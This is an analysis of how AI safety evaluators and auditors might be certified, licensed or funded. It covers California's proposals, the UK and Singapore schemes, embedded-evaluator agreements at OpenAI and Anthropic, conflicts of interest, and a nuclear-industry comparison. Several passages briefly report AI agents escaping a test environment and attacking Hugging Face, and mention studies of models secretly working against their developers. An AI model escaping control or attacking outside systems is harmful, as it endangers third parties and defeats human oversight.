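A legal duty to be audited brings in customers who would not otherwise have paid for an audit, and some of them will want the cheapest or most lenient auditor. Factories in Gujarat had to submit audits, and many bought false ones. An audit duty therefore makes it more important to control who may audit, but it also makes a strict test riskier. If too few auditors pass, companies can't comply with the law, and legislators will be under pressure to lower the standard.

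California may soon combine both kinds of rule. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

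Under these proposals, the state would license independent verification organisations. These organisations would turn state standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their full findings, as UA.News reports. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or technical expertise. The panel also suggested that officials might assign evaluations to organisations instead of letting developers choose their own evaluators, according to CalMatters.

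Supporters of licensing worry more about auditors' dependence on AI companies than about their incompetence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A personal certificate would not change that pressure. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to the panel's idea of assigning auditors, though it also tested other changes. The panel also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to public computing facilities rather than to a fund for audits.

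Friedman's exception for harm to outsiders is the best theoretical argument for licensing. But a licence would make the state decide who is competent while experts still disagree, and it could exclude good evaluators from a field that has too few. A narrow licence for work on the most dangerous models would limit these problems. Even then, a voluntary credential could help a licensed organisation choose its staff.

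Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass a bill based on these recommendations within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly after taking over in January if they don't, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

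### The schemes side by side

| | Who gets the mark | What they must show | Who is in charge | Sanctions | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK consortium | Individuals | Not settled; a skills framework and code are in preparation | BCS leads, with government support | Not settled | First-year work under way |
| Singapore's programme | Testing firms | Technical services, track record, finances and capacity | AI Verify Foundation | Must requalify after 12 months | Due to open in the third quarter of 2026 |
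| Frontier auditor program | Individuals and organisations | Basic competence, with optional specialties; staff credentials and quality management for organisations | Evaluation community, with a proposed oversight body | Loss of credential, and fines if legislators agree | Proposal |
| California's AB 1405 | Persons or firms that do covered audits | Information about themselves and their methods | Government Operations Agency | Removal and referral to the attorney general | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 |
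| California's SB 813 | Organisations | Expertise, credible methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or end of designation | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |

### Certifying people or accrediting firms

Certifying firms suits the parts of the job that no individual evaluator controls. An evaluator can't keep a dangerous model secure on an insecure company network, or finish a four-week evaluation in four days because the employer promised it. The firm also negotiates access and decides whether to publish unfavorable findings. A frontier audit needs several kinds of expert, so it also makes sense to assess the team, as AB 1405 does.

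A client who hires an accredited firm still does not know which evaluators will do the work. If a firm has 40 evaluators, ten of them certified, and picks three at random for each job, there is a 41% chance that none of the three is certified. Accreditation based on the number of certified staff would not prevent this unless it also required a certified person to lead each job. A firm can also lose its best people soon after an assessment, and under a 12-month scheme like Singapore's its mark could stay valid for most of a year.

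Individuals keep their credentials when they change jobs, so two certified evaluators who leave a large organisation can start their own firm and show those credentials to clients. Firm accreditation tends to favour companies with a track record and healthy finances, which are two of Singapore's criteria. A personal credential might also help an evaluator resist an employer who wants a softer report, since the evaluator could lose the credential for making a false statement. This protection is weak when nobody checks the reports, as in Gujarat.

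Certifying firms takes less expert time than certifying individuals when there are only a few firms, as seems to be the case in frontier testing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 15 organisations employ 300 people who test frontier models. If a practical examination takes two examiners a full day per candidate, testing everyone would need 600 days of expert time, while inspecting each organisation for ten expert days would need 150. In ordinary AI assurance, where Britain alone has hundreds of companies, many of them small, inspecting every firm would be slow and examining individuals looks more practical.

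Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues would probably regard the choice between certifying people and certifying firms as secondary. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. It argued that the institutions around the auditor must also be designed to let outsiders take part effectively. A certified person or firm can still see only what the developer chooses to show them. A scheme that admits only established firms could also make it harder for academics and campaigners to examine AI systems, whereas a personal credential might help them argue for access.

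Certifying individuals and inspecting organisations work best together, as in CREST's scheme for penetration testing. For frontier models, it seems sensible to inspect organisations first, because there are few of them and the main worries are access, security and independence. Once a credible examination exists, each organisation could name a certified lead for every evaluation. For the wider assurance market, Britain's decision to begin with individuals is easier to defend, provided clients don't mistake a promise to follow a code of ethics for proof of skill.

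## How the structure of the AI sector affects uptake

People who evaluate AI systems or manage their risks work in two different labour markets. In the broad market, companies, hospitals and public bodies that use AI mostly hire people they have never met. In the frontier market, a few developers choose among a few evaluation organisations whose work they already know. A credential helps strangers trust each other, so it is clearly useful in the broad market. It may add little in the frontier market, where an evaluator's main difficulty is getting access to the models.

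### The broad market

The most useful figures on the broad market are British. The UK government counted over 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs across all AI assurance, not just in independent firms, and estimated that the sector added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It also mentions an estimate of 161 British assurance firms without explaining the difference, though the lower figure presumably uses a narrower definition. Neither count measures how many organisations need an AI safety manager, since almost any large company that uses AI might want one.

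The larger count averages about 24 people per company, so a typical employer can personally know only a tiny part of the sector's workforce. The government forecasts that the sector could be worth over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The government promotes the industry and its forecast is optimistic, but even much slower growth would bring in many people without a record in the field.

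A trusted credential could save these employers money. Suppose an employer spends $3,000 on interviews and trial tasks to judge an applicant it doesn't know, and a credential would make those checks unnecessary. A person who deals with ten unfamiliar employers or clients while the credential is valid would save them $30,000 in total, which is more than the $25,000 cost of the examination in the worked example of uptake. A person who deals with only two would save them $6,000. (These figures are invented too.)

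### The frontier market

OpenAI's choice of testers suggests how small the frontier market is. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR and Apollo Research were also among the four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a time, that OpenAI appointed in November 2026. The other two were Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

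The organisations are small as well as few. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Developers' own safety teams are somewhat larger. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own. Even three times that number would be less than a tenth of the British assurance workforce.

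Developers also check individual assessors. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) A developer that checks each assessor's record itself has little use for a certificate issued by another organization.

### What changes a credential's value

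Five features of a market affect how much a credential is worth, and the two markets differ on all of them.

| | Broad market | Frontier market |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Many, often without experts of their own | A few developers with expert staff |
| Sellers | Hundreds of firms and thousands of individuals | A few organisations with known names |
| Staff movement | Between employers that may not know each other | Among developers and evaluators that do |
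| Access to the system | Usually comes with the job or contract | The developer decides case by case |
| Payment | The employer or client that uses the result | Donors, governments or the developer under assessment |

A credential saves more duplicated checking when many organizations hire evaluators, but no single employer can then make it standard. When only a few organizations hire them, the need is smaller, but two or three developers could make a credential a de facto requirement almost at once by asking for it in their contracts. A credential for frontier AI work could therefore spread quickly without being very informative, if developers wanted a public sign that their evaluators were qualified.

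When there are few sellers, buyers can usually judge each one separately, and eBay's quality badge had less effect where a few sellers dominated. Outsiders who rely on a frontier evaluator's report are less able to judge the evaluator than the developer is. Contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the evaluator's work, and even the terms of the contract, as confidential, and require written approval before publication. A credential for frontier evaluators would therefore be more useful to an insurer or government department than to the developer that hired the evaluator.

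A portable credential normally helps staff who change jobs, but in the frontier market they often move between organisations that already know them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she says that METR competes directly with the developers for staff. METR can probably learn more about such recruits from a former colleague than from an examination. But these moves create conflicts of interest that a reference may not mention. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them, often because they cannot sell them yet. A credential whose code required holders to declare their shares would give readers information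 about these conflicts that an evaluator's technical reputation does not.

Developers' control over access to their models affects uptake most. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement, because anyone can download them. But METR needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". A certificate would not change that balance of power unless a law, a contract or an insurer gave its holders a right to see the model.

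Who pays for an evaluation affects what kind of evaluator they want. A hospital that pays for a test of its own chatbot will suffer if the test is wrong, so it has good reason to look for a competent evaluator. A frontier developer may want competence too, but a favourable report helps it launch its product, which may also give it a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

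In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. As public concern grew, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

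The companies still decide most of the details. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that developers seemed to be setting the terms of their own safety protocols (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The accord's reported terms do not specify how an evaluator should prove competence.

Anthropic first brought in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic brought in six METR employees and gave them company equipment, office space and internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot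 audit a frontier developer. He thought they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. Krell sells security services, but the small size of the team supports his point, and certifying all six would not give them more time.

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research sends six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
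- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Goodfire examines models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Critics pointed out that these terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to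 more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

This dispute was about what evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish, and a certificate of competence does not settle those questions. Hardly anyone questioned the evaluators' skill. Even thezvi, who thought OpenAI had broken its promise, called the four organisations good picks.

#### The disputed dismissals

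OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a few weeks before it announced the agreements. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that Korbak and Balesni believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

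Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The dismissals may still affect evaluations, because evaluators rely on employees to explain what the documents leave out, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. A professional code could set rules for how certified staff on both sides handle confidential evidence, but it could not protect an employee from dismissal.

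### Who pays the evaluators

METR avoids payment from the companies it assesses. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its income has grown very fast. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

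Donations do not make METR completely independent. Developers give it free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive, and access to unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Other evaluators do take money from developers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but a company can still pay in full for an unfavourable report and hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry that their business would dry up.

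Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic pays directly for its embedded work, and Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the Claude models. NPR found that the companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases about the embedding. Accenture's evaluators may be excellent and may never hear from the sales side, but individual certificates would not show the public whether the two groups are separate. The public would need to know who reports to whom and whether an unfavorable evaluation could hurt the larger contract.

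#### Pooled funding

Anthropic argues that pooled or government money should pay for evaluation in the long term. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar proposal in comments to Jefferson Public Radio. She compared the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a more detailed version of the idea, in which each large AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period, so that they and the company didn't become too comfortable with each other.

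Such a fund would create a use for a credential in the frontier market. Its managers would lack the developers' close knowledge of evaluators, so they would need another way to decide who is qualified. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a record in red-teaming and strong internal security as minimum criteria, with formal accreditation to follow once standards exist. A personal credential could be part of the evidence, particularly for new organisations without a record.

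A central fund to pay evaluators would leave some problems unsolved. Such a fund was one part of the package that made pollution auditors more honest in Gujarat, but factories there could not turn away the auditors assigned to them. An AI developer could refuse to admit an evaluator even if the fund had paid for one. Rotating evaluators regularly would also be difficult with so few organisations to choose from. And if the developers' own industry body starts the fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, outsiders will want to know who appoints its managers.

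### Nuclear power after 1979

A small group of powerful companies can sometimes enforce strict standards on one another. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the utilities cooperated because another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

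The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it rates the plants and tells the utilities' chief executives how their plants compare. A chief executive with a poor rating has to face peers who know about it and whose own businesses are at risk.

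The federal regulator and the industry's insurer reinforced peer pressure among nuclear utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine a utility or close its plant. The mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required INPO membership and took INPO's ratings into account when it set premiums. INPO's criticism alone had little effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management it had faulted for years. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning account of the company's management, and senior executives left. It is hard to say how much of the industry's later improvement was due to INPO and how much to the regulator, because both became stricter after 1979.

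Frontier developers are in a similar position to the utilities in some ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the demands for regulation covered the whole industry. Only six companies signed the White House accord, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. In principle they could agree to admit peer inspectors and share the results among themselves.

The AI sector lacks several of these conditions, however. American utilities mostly served separate areas and had little to lose by showing each other how they ran a plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The utilities' technology was also fairly settled, unlike AI. The Frontier Model Forum could host a similar system, but so far it has described its members' practices rather than prescribed standards. Above all, no American AI regulator has the powers that the Nuclear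 Regulatory Commission used at Peach Bottom.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) accredits each US nuclear plant's training programmes through its academy and does not rely on a portable credential for individuals. The federal government licenses reactor operators. If frontier AI developers copied this approach, they might inspect organisations and their training without certifying individuals.

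### Which occupation gets the work

Accountants, IT auditors, computing societies and specialist evaluators all claim part of AI assurance, as Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of these systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

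AIUC is a start-up that insures AI agents. It also maintains AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of agents, and accredits audit firms, rather than their employees, to check companies against it. The first accredited firm was Schellman, which specialises in IT audits. Insuring agents may give AIUC a reason to keep its standards strict, since it loses money when an insured agent causes damage. But it also gains from selling more policies, and a strict auditor could slow those sales.

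The AICPA has a large membership, long experience of evidence and documentation, and rules on auditors' independence. If it reserves the new reviews for licensed accounting firms, as it does with its SOC 2 reports on data security, its members will gain a protected share of the broad market without having to show that they understand AI best. Their claim to independence is weaker in the frontier market because, according to Anthropic, Deloitte and PwC belong to the network of partners that helps companies adopt Claude. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, which collapsed in the early 2000s and whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from consulting for the company.

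IT auditors can say that they already inspect the controls around complicated software, and ISACA has given them an AI credential to show clients. Computing societies have a broader claim to this work, since BCS leads the British consortium on the assurance profession and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals already certifies data scientists. These groups offer training, codes of conduct and experience of running examinations, but less expertise in finding dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

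Specialist evaluators know the work best, and some have begun to write their own rules. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard applies to each evaluation and does not require evaluators to pass an exam. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have also signed a letter calling for standards, including full editorial control for evaluators and the same access that developers give their own safety staff.

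AI developers are also trying to shape evaluation standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and aims to inform future standards. The advice may be sound, since developers know a great deal about testing. But if a credential were based mainly on such a playbook, the companies would have helped set the standard for the people who evaluate their products.

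Accountants and IT auditors will most likely split the work with specialist testers. The accountants and auditors have the clients and staff to take most of the work on records, controls and management systems. Specialists will probably keep the testing of dangerous abilities as long as developers choose the testers, because developers can recognise the difference in skill. It is least clear who will get the work when a buyer wants both services, such as an insurer deciding whether an agent is safe enough to cover.

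### Whether frontier hiring will come to resemble the broad market

Growing demand could force frontier organisations to hire people their staff don't already know. Vals AI, which builds tests for AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. METR had 35 staff in August, and Barnes wanted to make the team many times larger. Even tripling would mean hiring 70 people. Personal recommendations may not produce enough candidates, particularly if government institutes, insurers and new testing firms are hiring at the same time.

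Legislation could add to the pressure for certification. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test AI companies. Andrew Freedman, whose policy group Fathom helped to draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. California's and Illinois's laws may also create work for organisations that developers do not know. An organisation that had to hire quickly and convince a regulator of its competence would have much more reason to value a credential than METR has today.

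Current hiring problems support this prediction less than they seem to. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's visit to METR, says the organisation was offering up to $503,000 a year and still couldn't find enough people. Barnes said the limit was now talent rather than money. If too few people can do the work, a certificate will only help employers recognise those people sooner. It would add to the supply only if studying for it taught the skills, or if the examination found able people unknown to the field.

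METR can also look for those people without relying on a credential. Unlike a small hospital, it has the resources to set applicants a trial task and judge the results itself, and its own staff are probably better examiners than a new certification body could recruit.

Human work may not grow as fast as the number of evaluations. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. For now, that makes experienced human judgement more valuable. If the agents improve, a few well-known people could supervise a lot of testing, and the frontier market would still employ few people however much money entered it.

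Developers also have reason to keep choosing people they know. An embedded evaluator can see training data, source code and unreleased models, so the company wants someone discreet as well as skilled, and an examination is poor evidence of discretion. OpenAI dismissed three of its own employees over the handling of sensitive information, and it is unlikely to give someone it doesn't know this kind of access because they hold a certificate.

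A credential is therefore most likely to be adopted by people and organisations that are not yet established in the frontier market. A researcher from a country without a large AI industry could use it to get a first interview, and a newly licensed testing organisation could use its staff's credentials to satisfy a regulator. The people who lead evaluations at the largest developers will probably keep getting that work through their track records and contacts, unless someone other than the developer gains the power to choose them.
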